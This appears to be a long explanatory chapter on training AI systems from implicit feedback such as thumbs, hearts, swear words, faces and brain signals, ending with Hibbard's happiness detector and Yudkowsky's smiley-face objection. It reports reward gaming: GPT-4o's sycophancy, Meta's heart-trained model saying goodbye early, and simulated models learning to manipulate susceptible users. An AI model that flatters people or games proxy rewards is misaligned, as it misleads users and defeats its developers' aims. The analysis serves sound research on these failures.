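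Correcting one fault in a signal can lead to the opposite fault, as happened with GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves only one keystroke. GitHub began to also count the accepted characters that programmers keep, and reports a 20% increase in them and a 12% higher acceptance rate. But an early version trained by reinforcement learning wrote completions that were too long and contained too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

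### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

Users can give ChatGPT explicit feedback by rating an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

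A small calculation shows how an extra signal can do this without anyone touching the original one. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a predictor of thumbs-up gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The total reward is the primary score plus *w* times the thumbs score:

| Weight *w* | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
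| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The order of the two answers flips at *w* = 1/3. Below that, the thumbs data doesn't change which one wins, so an engineer who tried a small weight might conclude that the signal was harmless.

OpenAI has not said how much weight it gave each signal, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

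Before launching the model, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which measure thumbs ratings along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings is likely to do well on such a test, whether or not it has become more useful. The A/B results and automated evaluations were good, but none of the evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

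By the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it takes much longer to measure. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for quitting her job can press thumbs-up within seconds, but may need a year to find out whether the advice was good. In its later account, which concentrates on how it decides to release a model, the company committed to adding sycophancy tests and to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

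### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model named P[Love] to predict the probability that a reply would get one. They chose hearts partly because giving them correlated with returning to the chatbot. A rate of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who enjoy the chatbot may both give hearts and return, so this doesn't show that earning hearts makes people return.

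Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the detector's training set of one million examples. Given one new reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the detector scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love], the detector's estimate of the probability of a heart, on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. A company could use such a detector to predict how people will react to a new version before they see it.

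None of those ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the weight of P[Love] alongside the rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave each at least a million user prompts.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
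| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The smaller gain only just reached statistical significance, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though Meta assigned users, not prompts, to versions. If a few users gave many of the hearts, the margin of error should be wider.

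The increase in goodbyes came from the way people use hearts. They often add one at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The trained model then started saying goodbye early. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

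The detector was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused a request. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. To limit the goodbyes, they kept the Love weight low. At a weight of 0.1 they saw no repetitive goodbyes, although the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. For future work, they suggest optimizing for hearts only where the helpfulness score is high.

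*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) describes internal Facebook documents showing that, from 2017, the site's ranking algorithm counted an emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that posts with many reactions kept people engaged. "Angry" counted as much as "love", so on reactions alone a post that angered 1,000 people outscored one that 4,000 people liked. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that posts likely to draw such reactions were also likely to contain misinformation, spam or clickbait.

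The magazine Reason objected that "love" had far more influence overall, because users clicked it 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. That is true of the total, but each post is ranked on its own reactions, so an infuriating post could rank high on "angry" reactions alone. The Cato Institute notes that Facebook eventually cut the weight of "angry" to zero.

### A list of swear words

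The simplest fixed detector in a current product may be one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. On 31 March 2026, developers found that Anthropic had accidentally shipped a file containing the program's full source code (Kim, 2026, *The Claude Code Source Leak*). The code included a pattern that searches each user message for signs of frustration. *Claude Knows When You're Mad*, by Toji OpenClaw, prints the pattern, which contains "wtf", "horrible", "awful", "so frustrating", "this sucks", "screw this", "damn it" and some stronger expressions. Slashdot also lists "omfg", so the printed version may be incomplete.

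As a function, the detector is *D*(*x*) = 1 if message *x* contains any listed phrase, and 0 otherwise. It takes no account of context, which makes its mistakes easy to work out from the printed list:

| Message | Pattern matches? | What the user means |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up the awful indentation in this file." | Yes | An ordinary request; the code is awful, not the assistant |
| "wtf, that actually worked!" | Yes | Delight |
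| "Add 'horrible' to our list of negative words." | Yes | The word is data |
| "Label the diagram: turn each screw this way." | Yes | Nothing to do with frustration |
| "You deleted my tests again." | No | A serious complaint |
| "This is really frustrating." | No | The list has only "so frustrating" |
| "Dammit." | No | The list has only "damn it" |
| "Forget it, I'll do it myself." | No | The user has given up |

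The first four are false positives and the others are false negatives. The pattern would also miss complaints in French, and it would score people who swear cheerfully as angrier than people who are furious but polite.

According to the reports, Anthropic used the pattern to log complaints, not to train the model. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* quotes a developer who found that a match silently records the message as negative and doesn't change the assistant's behaviour. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that the signal feeds a dashboard the company uses to see whether people are having a good experience. Kim explains in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* that matching text costs practically nothing, while running a language model on every message would be expensive.

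For that purpose, a crude detector may be good enough. Suppose the pattern catches 30% of frustrated messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If frustration rises from 5% to 8% of messages after an update, the flagged share rises from 2.45% to 3.32%. The flagged share understates how common frustration is, but it still shows the increase, provided the error rates stay about the same.

Training on the flag would undermine that condition. If each match lowered the model's score, the model could improve its score by steering people away from the listed words specifically, for instance towards quiet resignation, which the pattern doesn't catch. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, warns in the same article that signals collected for one purpose can end up in other parts of a product.

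### Who gives feedback, and what a reply means

A language model can interpret complaints better than a word list can, but satisfied users usually just make their next request without commenting on the answer. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 82% expressed no clear feedback on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

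In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found much more feedback. They hand-labelled conversations from WildChat and a second collection, LMSYS, and more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition, since they also count a rephrased request, or a request for missing information such as "Could you label the y-axis?", as negative feedback.

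Feedback is hard to detect even with a settled definition. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label every message in these conversations. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. GPT-4o-mini is a small language model, so a current one might do better.

Unequal response rates also distort ratings. Suppose an answer pleases 9,000 users and displeases 1,000. If 1% of the pleased users press thumbs-up and 20% of the displeased press thumbs-down, the company receives 90 positive ratings and 200 negative ones. This would do little harm if those two rates were the same for every answer, because better answers would still score higher.

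At Meta, hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. The gains from training were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Suppose half of a million messages come from people looking for company, who give hearts to 1% of replies, and half from people with tax questions, who give hearts to 0.01%. The first group gives 5,000 hearts and the second 50. A chattier tone that raised the first figure by 5% would add 250 hearts, more than offsetting the loss of all 50 from the second group. The incentive favours the users who react most readily, and in experiments with simulated users, models have learned to target susceptible users for manipulation.

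Some users also praise a model for doing what it shouldn't. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. Peng and colleagues found that people also complained about correct refusals. They used a language model to find these complaints and corrected 572 labels in a dataset of about 186,000. In tests where the right choice was to refuse, a reward model trained on the corrected data was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the corrections.

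That is a large effect for 0.3% of the data, but accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0% where the right choice was to answer a harmless request. The corrected detector was better overall than the uncorrected one, which had favoured answering almost everything, but it favoured refusals too often.

A reward model trained on user replies can be competitive without paid annotators comparing pairs of answers. The larger of Peng and colleagues' two models scored 69.7% on the hard part of one benchmark, which tests whether a reward model looks past style and length. The best conventional model in their comparison scored 62.8%. On another benchmark, their model scored 86.0% and the best model scored 95.1%. For the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users gave consistently better results, so a company would benefit from limiting how much of its training data comes from its most talkative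 customers.

The benefit for the chatbot itself is less consistent. Peng and colleagues used their reward model to train a language model and reported improvements in mathematics, creative writing and following instructions. Liu and colleagues trained two small models more directly, making them more likely to give answers that had drawn praise and less likely to give answers that had drawn complaints. One model improved in most tests, while the other barely changed on short questions and got worse on long, complex ones.

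They also used the content of the complaints, by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers to address the users' objections and training the small models on the rewrites. Compared with training on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to randomly chosen requests, this gave better results on short questions in three of four cases and worse results on complex ones in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complex requests already spelled out what the user wanted, and that learning to infer unspoken wishes may have made the models follow such instructions less closely. For example, a model that learned to label the y-axis from one user's complaint may do so even when the next user asks for a plot without a label.

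## Facial expressions, voices and brain signals

People's faces and voices keep reacting after they stop pressing feedback buttons. A detector that uses facial reactions has to identify the person's facial movements and then infer what the person thought. Software is fairly good at identifying the movements when the picture is clear. Inferring the thought is harder, because people can smile at things they dislike and keep a straight face at things they approve of.

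### From video to a score

A face-reading detector usually works in four steps:

1. It finds the face in each frame of the video.
2. It measures what the face and head are doing. Many systems use *action units*, a standard list of visible muscle movements such as lowering the brows or pulling up the corners of the lips. They also record the head's position and angle.
3. It lines up this record with what the agent was doing at the time.
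4. A trained network turns a stretch of the record into a prediction, such as the probability that the agent has just done something the viewer wanted.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a toolkit called OpenFace for the first two steps. It produces about 40 numbers per frame, so a three-second reaction at 30 frames a second yields more than 3,500. To reduce this, they merged neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each measurement. Because the camera may sit anywhere, they also subtracted a running average from the head position. Finally, they computed how fast the head was moving back and forth, which reveals nods and shakes.

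The third step is harder with facial expressions than with button presses. People always press a button after the action they are judging, but they can show a facial reaction before it, for instance when the owner sees the tray begin to tilt. Cui and colleagues found that reactions tended to fall between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. A household robot that changes its action every 0.3 seconds would take about 21 actions in that time, and the owner's wince could be a reaction to any of them.

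### EMPATHIC: watching a taxi earn money

Cui and colleagues wanted to learn from people who were not trying to teach. To know what these viewers wanted, they gave them a stake in the outcome. Seventeen participants, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid of 64 squares. It earned $6 for each passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Each participant started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three rounds, and gained or lost chips according to how the taxi drove. The taxi switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which gave people plenty to react to. The researchers told participants only that they were recording reactions for research.

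Before they built a detector, the six researchers tried the job themselves. They watched a participant's face beside a disguised version of the game, in which colours hid what each object was, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward. They measured success with Kendall's τ, which for three objects is

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 3.

A random ranking scores 0 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers' average scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, with an overall mean of 0.21, so they put about 60% of pairs in the right order. Only the best researcher, who ordered 78% of pairs correctly, did significantly better than chance. Even people who designed the experiment evidently differ a lot in how well they read faces.

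The detector was a neural network that received the face and head measurements and predicted which of the three rewards the taxi had just collected. It did not receive the state of the game, so in principle it could be used with a different task. During training, it also had to predict gestures that two of the researchers had marked by hand, such as smiles, nods and eye-rolls. On rounds held back from training, its rankings were significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024, or about 0.02 without gesture prediction). The network had trained on other recordings of the same seventeen people, so the test did not include anyone new.

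A live test with ten new people came next. The pandemic had closed the laboratory, so the researchers recruited friends and ran the sessions at home, without pay and without the practice round. The taxi considered all six possible rankings of the three objects. It began by treating them as equally likely, and after each reaction it updated them by the rule

P(*m* | *q*, *x*) ∝ P(*q* | *x*, *m*) × P(*m*),

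where *m* is a possible ranking, *q* is what the taxi hit or picked up, and *x* is the viewer's reaction. It then drove as if the likeliest ranking were true. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than random driving would have. In seven, the ranking it ended up favouring was one that leads to the best driving. Two of the six rankings put passengers first, so a blind guess would have managed this about a third of the time. In only three sessions did the taxi become nearly certain.

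This is evidence that an agent can learn from live faces, but the agent only had to choose among six theories about what the person wanted, one of which was bound to be true. A household robot can't start with such a list.

The detector also worked on a second task. Fourteen of the original participants watched a robot arm sort objects, earning $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and losing $1 for anything else. The researchers averaged the detector's scores across all viewers for each of eight arm movements, and ranking the movements by these averages matched their true order fairly well (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). A robot at home often has only one person's face to read, so it often couldn't average across viewers in this way.

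Frowns tended to follow bad events, and nods tended to follow good ones. Smiles made up a large share of all the gestures but did not correlate strongly with either kind of event, although several earlier systems had counted every smile as positive feedback. People's faces also looked much the same after a $1 loss as after a $5 loss, so a robot with this detector might learn that its owner minds both a smudged glass and a broken window without learning which she minds more.

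Cui and colleagues also tried to predict the *advantage* of an action, which is what a button press is taken to represent in the COACH algorithm. These networks memorised their training data and did no better on new data than a constant guess. The researchers suspect that the problem is timing, because a person's face can look almost identical at two neighbouring moments even though the agent did something good in one and something bad in the other.

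### The faces of 498 Mario trainers

Li and colleagues collected a much larger set of faces by running their experiment in a science museum in Amsterdam. Visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The agent used TAMER, a method that learns to predict the trainer's key presses. Of 561 participants, 498 provided usable data. A camera filmed them all, but the agents learned only from the key presses.

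The researchers falsely told some participants that their facial expressions would also train the agent, and they showed some participants a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of the friends or relatives training in the same room. They then gave a neural network the video from one second before each key press to one second after, and had it classify the press as positive or negative. There were about 207,000 presses, and the researchers always tested the network on people it had not been trained on.

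| Told that faces count | Leaderboard | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 109 | 66% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 70% |
| No | Yes | 135 | 73% |
| Yes | Yes | 154 | 78% |

Guessing gives about 50%. People who believed their faces counted moved their mouths more, and competition increased movement across almost the whole face. The 78% therefore comes from people who were partly posing while trying to beat their siblings. The 66% is closer to what a robot could achieve with an owner who isn't thinking about the camera.

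Even 66% may be too optimistic for a home, because the key press marked the moment for the network to analyse. The robot's camera would record hours of video in which the owner mostly reacts to the radio or the children, or doesn't react at all, and the detector would have to find the few relevant seconds without a key press.

Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions and replaced each press with the network's prediction of it, so no agent in this study learned from a face while its trainer watched. In three of the four conditions, the agents did only a little better than agents given random feedback. In the fourth, where accuracy was highest, they scored around 10, compared with around 20 for agents that always received the correct sign. Both scores are low in a game that awards 100 points for finishing a level.

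Even a detector that never mistook a positive press for a negative one would have produced a mediocre player. The agents' scores rose early and then fell, apparently because trainers moved on to harder skills, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. The original presses varied in strength, because several could add up and TAMER spread each one over recent actions. Agents trained on them later recovered, but agents that received only a plus or a minus did not. Li and colleagues suggest that a detector should predict the strength of feedback as well as its sign. The taxi experiment gives some reason to doubt that faces show strength clearly, at least for losses.

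### Voices and brain waves

*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Axelsson and Skantze in which people listened to a robot talk about paintings. The clearest signs of negative feedback were facial expressions, tone of voice and the small noises listeners make to show that they are following. Another study it describes suggests that non-verbal signs of emotion carry over better from one task to another, while the words people use depend heavily on the situation. "Left a bit", for example, is a complaint to a robot hanging a picture but an ordinary instruction to one parking a car.

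Researchers are still building the shared datasets needed for this work. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) invited teams to detect a robot's conversational failures in 16 hours of recorded conversation, using measurements of speech, face and head position together.

Li and colleagues mention two projects that computed a score from an audience's laughs and smiles and used it as a reward to adjust a robot's jokes. Comedy is one of the few jobs where getting a laugh is very nearly the goal. In a kitchen, the same formula would reward a robot for dropping a plate if that made people laugh.

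Brain signals might avoid some of this ambiguity because people can't easily fake them. When someone notices an error, electrodes on the scalp pick up a characteristic change in voltage called an *error-related potential*. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* turned it into a reward with a simple formula:

*r* = 1 − *p*,

where *p* is the probability, according to a decoder, that the last two seconds of brain activity contain an error response. If the decoder is 90% sure that the person saw a mistake, the reward is 0.1. If it is 10% sure, the reward is 0.9. The decoder was a small neural network that stayed frozen while the agent learned.

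The agent was a simulated robot arm that had to move a can past a lemon, a bottle and other obstacles. The researchers compared three rewards. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The dense reward added hand-designed points for staying near an ideal path, and the third combined the brain-based reward with sparse task signals. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain-based reward, 54% with the dense reward and none with the sparse reward.

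The decoder's accuracy was typically between 70% and 90%, and barely above chance for some people, so the result shows that a learner can tolerate a noisy error signal. But nobody watched the arm. During the simulation, the researchers replayed existing recordings of brain signals from twelve people who had watched a robot do unexpected things. The study therefore doesn't show that someone watching this arm would produce error signals at the right moments, when it passed too close to the lemon.

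The formula also has a weakness seen in the button experiments. An arm that hovers in mid-air without bothering anyone could receive close to 1 at every step, though the separate reward for finishing the task gives it an incentive to move. An error response also depends on the person noticing something wrong, so the chipped glass at the back of the cupboard would produce none.

### Robots that watch for their own mistakes

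Much recent work is on whether a robot can tell from people's reactions that it has just made a mistake. Researchers have mostly stopped trying to score everything an agent does.

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a system that does this live. A robot arm helped people assemble a bench and pack boxes, and it made planned mistakes, such as putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. The system monitored the user's facial action units. If more than half of a four-second window looked like a reaction to an error, and the robot had moved within the past three seconds, the robot paused. It also paused if a language model classified something the user said as a possible reaction to an error. After pausing, it asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the user said nothing was wrong, the system temporarily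 became less sensitive.

Fourteen people used this system, and another fourteen used one that relied entirely on spoken complaints. With the face-reading system, the robot detected every error that people reported seeing. In the assembly task, detection took an average of 9.0 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for the other system. The paper's percentages imply that facial reactions led to the detection of only about 23% of the errors in assembly and 46% in packing. Users told the robot about most of the others. They spoke up sooner than the other group did, perhaps because the robot's questions encouraged them to.

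Asking the user limits the harm from detection errors. If the detector misreads a yawn, the user has to answer one unnecessary question, but the robot learns nothing false. A facial reaction can therefore be a good reason to ask even when it is too ambiguous to serve as a score. One participant hadn't planned to report a mistake until the robot asked, and another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong.

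Janssens and colleagues had a much less encouraging result. Forty people each had six conversations with a robot that explained recipes and sometimes interrupted, rambled, left things out or said something irrelevant. After each exchange they pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake, and they marked 27% of about 2,600 exchanges as mistakes. The study used these judgements as the correct answers, whereas most earlier studies had relied on outside observers or assumed that people noticed every planned error.

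The researchers tried several versions of a face-reading network and measured each by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen mistake a higher score than a randomly chosen normal exchange. The best network got 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The same approach reached 0.78 on short internet clips of people looking plainly confused or neutral, so it could detect exaggerated confusion.

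The pipeline may be partly at fault. To save computation, the system picked the three moments in each exchange when the face moved most. In a check, this found only 61% of the moments that a person had marked as important. But people did no better with the complete clips. Seventeen raters watched 20 silent clips and were right 56% of the time. Six of the clips showed mistakes, so answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%, as high as the best rater. The raters agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

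The most likely explanation is that the users noticed the mistakes but didn't show it. They knew they could press a button, nothing important depended on the recipe, and the robot never reacted to their expressions. Museum visitors racing their families had more reason to grimace. An owner at home would probably react more visibly than the recipe users but less than the museum visitors, and her expressions might become less informative once she learned that the robot ignored them.

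Better cameras help somewhat. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, filmed people from below with a device worn around the neck and detected robot errors better than with OpenFace or ordinary video. The method generalised especially well to new reactions from people already in its training data. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) likewise detected repeated failures across varied interactions with the same person, but it did not test the models on people absent from the training data, and a detector fixed before release would be used only on such people.

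General-purpose language models that accept images can be used without the specialised training. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such models on about 11,000 labelled photographs of faces, asking them to choose an emotion from a list. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the expected label 62% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing. It got 82% of the happy faces right, but only 43% of the fearful ones and 9% of the contemptuous ones. GPT-5 scored 23% overall, largely because it tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry.

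Newer models may do considerably better, and the researchers' own specially trained model beat all 20. But the benchmark only measures whether a model's answers match the dataset's labels, which record how somebody classified each face. A model could match every label and still fail to detect whether the person in the photograph was happy.

### Does a smile mean approval?

Psychologists have argued for decades about how closely facial expressions match feelings. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and Emotional Messages of Smiling*, observed people at a bowling alley. Bowlers seldom smiled while facing the pins after a good roll, but they often smiled when they turned to face their friends. Smiling seemed to depend more on company than on success. A robot alone with its owner might therefore see few smiles even when she approves of its work, unless she treats it as company.

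People also smile when things go badly. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) first asked participants to act frustrated, and in 90% of cases they did not smile. When the researchers then frustrated them for real, they smiled in 90% of cases, although they reported being very frustrated. A detector trained on the acted expressions would have wrongly learned that frustrated people rarely smile. Frustrated and delighted smiles developed differently over time, and a program that tracked this could tell them apart with 92% accuracy, while human judges were worse than chance at recognising the frustrated ones. A detector that treats all smiles alike ignores these differences, which were visible on video at least in this laboratory.

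The broadest sceptical review is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues. They accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. But people also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache. The review therefore distinguishes *reliability*, how often an emotion produces the expected expression, from *specificity*, how rarely anything else produces it, and a detector needs both. In *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), Durán and Fernández-Dols pooled studies that had measured emotions and faces together, and found that the expected expression appeared in only a minority of cases.

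The main evidence on the other side comes from *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), by Cowen, Keltner and colleagues. They used a neural network to label expressions in six million videos from 144 countries and compared these labels with what was happening in each video. Each of the sixteen expressions had its own typical contexts, and these associations were about 70% the same across twelve regions of the world. This would be hard to explain if faces carried no information about situations.

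The two sides disagree less than it may seem about whether to install a camera in a robot to read people's expressions. Cowen and colleagues found regularities by averaging over millions of videos, many of them filmed for others to see, and did not check what each person felt. A pattern can be very clear in an average of that size and still leave a great deal of doubt about what one person's smile means.

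How much doubt there is depends on how often the robot does something good. Suppose people smile at 80% of the behaviour they approve of and at 30% of the behaviour they don't. If *g* is the share of behaviour they approve of, the probability that a smile means approval is

P(approval | smile) = 0.8*g* / (0.8*g* + 0.3(1 − *g*)).

| Share of behaviour approved of | Approval, given a smile | Approval, given no smile |
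|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 3% |
| 50% | 73% | 22% |
| 90% | 96% | 72% |

A smile is decent evidence of approval when a robot does well half the time. But if the robot is a beginner that does well a tenth of the time, most smiles are responses to bad behaviour, because bad behaviour is so much more common. Smiles are therefore least reliable at the start of training, when the robot most needs guidance. With a very good robot, even a blank face usually means approval.

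These invented rates are close to measured ones. In the Mario study's first condition, the network correctly classified 62% of positive presses but also classified 31% of negative ones as positive. If only a tenth of the presses had been positive, about 18% of its "positive" readings would have been correct.

Repeated smiles can be stronger evidence than one. Under the invented rates, each smile multiplies the odds of approval by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. A beginner's routine has a 23% chance of being good after one smile, 44% after two and 68% after three. But this calculation treats each smile as independent evidence. If the owner laughs whenever the robot spins on its back, laughs after the first add no evidence, yet the robot becomes more confident that the routine is good. The 30% chance that a bad routine draws a smile is also an average, and training would favour the bad routines that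 draw smiles nearly every time.

### Whose face, and for whom

The rates also vary from person to person. A reserved owner might smile at 20% of what she approves of and 5% of what she doesn't. A smile from her would be stronger evidence than one from the more expressive owner, because it would multiply the odds of approval by 4 rather than 2.7. A fixed detector that scores smiles the same way in every home would miss this difference. If the manufacturer pooled the data from both homes to train one policy, the expressive owner's preferences would count for more, much as users who give hearts count for more at Meta. If an owner had Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the muscles of the face, the detector might classify her as indifferent no matter how pleased she was.

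Cui and colleagues warn that a detector may mislead an agent when it is used on people who are poorly represented in its training data. Their participants were all between 18 and 28 years old. The researchers expect a detector to be more accurate if it is trained on the particular person it will be used with. This is plausible, since detectors in the 2025 studies often did best on faces they had been trained on, but it would mean that the manufacturer could no longer test and freeze a single detector for everybody.

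Culture affects both how people express emotions on their faces and how annotators label those expressions. In *On the Universality and Cultural Specificity of Emotion Recognition* (2002), Elfenbein and Ambady combined many studies and found that people recognise emotions in foreign faces better than chance, but do better with faces from their own national or ethnic group. A detector trained on labels from annotators in one country would therefore repeat some of their misreadings when used in another. The 70% overlap that Cowen and colleagues report does not rule out this problem.

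People who know that a machine is watching may also change their facial expressions. Exaggerated expressions were easier to read in the Mario study, which suggests that this can be useful. But an owner who has to frown on purpose whenever the robot errs is back to giving explicit feedback, with more effort than pressing a button. She may also smile out of politeness or to hurry the robot along. Cui and colleagues describe a hospital robot that learns to move through busy corridors without getting in the way. One person who deliberately pulled faces at it could change how it behaved towards everybody else.

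### What EU law allows

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble gives reasons much like the psychologists' objections, citing limited reliability, a lack of specificity, limited generalisability, and differences in how people express emotions across cultures and situations. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people may not be free to refuse.

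The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which include faces and voices and can include brain signals. According to European Commission guidance, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, so an employer's coding assistant may still search messages for swear words. Elsewhere, including in private homes, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, and anyone who deploys it generally has to inform the people exposed to it.

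A warehouse robot like the one Stiber and colleagues built would be a harder case. Under the Act, detecting an obvious smile or frown isn't emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A manufacturer could argue that its robot infers only that something has gone wrong, but that argument is weaker for an approval detector that scores a worker's pleasure or annoyance. The manufacturer could also argue that the robot watches faces for safety, but that is hard to argue when the score is used to train the robot to pack boxes faster. If the robot used buttons instead, the question of emotion recognition wouldn't arise.

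## Hibbard's hard-wired recogniser of happiness and the smiley-face objection

In a 2001 magazine column, Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed basing the values of super-intelligent machines on a learned ability to recognise human happiness, starting with software that reads faces and voices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wrote about the dangers of such machines, replied that one of them might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard thought the example was silly, but it illustrates a practical problem for anyone who trains a detector and then freezes it. The detector may have learned a different concept from the one its designer had in mind, because both can fit the same examples.

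### Emotions instead of laws

Hibbard started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. He thought laws were a poor safeguard because they are always ambiguous and somebody has to interpret them. A super-intelligent machine might behave like a lawyer looking for loopholes. Animals, by contrast, learn from basic values such as eating and avoiding pain, and in humans Hibbard called these values emotions. He wanted machines to have one main emotion, an unconditional love for all people, and suggested creating it in two steps:

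1. Engineers build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language.
2. They hard-wire what these machines have learned into more intelligent machines, as innate values. People's happiness then reinforces the machines' behaviour, and people's unhappiness discourages it.

The first step trains a detector *D*, and the second freezes it. Its target is happiness, not approval or obedience.

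Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to treat those predictions as values. A robot that predicted harm to someone's health would have a reason to stop bringing them crisps every evening. He warned against relying on a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. If four people score 8 out of 10 and a fifth scores 2, the average is 6.8, and it rises to 8 if the fifth person dies. Hibbard wanted machines to act like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is most needed.

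### Yudkowsky's objection

The dispute began on a mailing list. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes Yudkowsky's early version of the objection, in which "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a machine that valued happy faces and voices. In a draft book chapter of 2006, the mannequins became molecular pictures of smiley faces. Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) gives the reasoning in full, and it comes down to five premises:

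1. Any set of labelled examples fits many different concepts.
2. Which of those concepts a classifier adopts depends on how it learns, not on what its designer meant.
3. Concepts that agree about every training example can disagree about something new.
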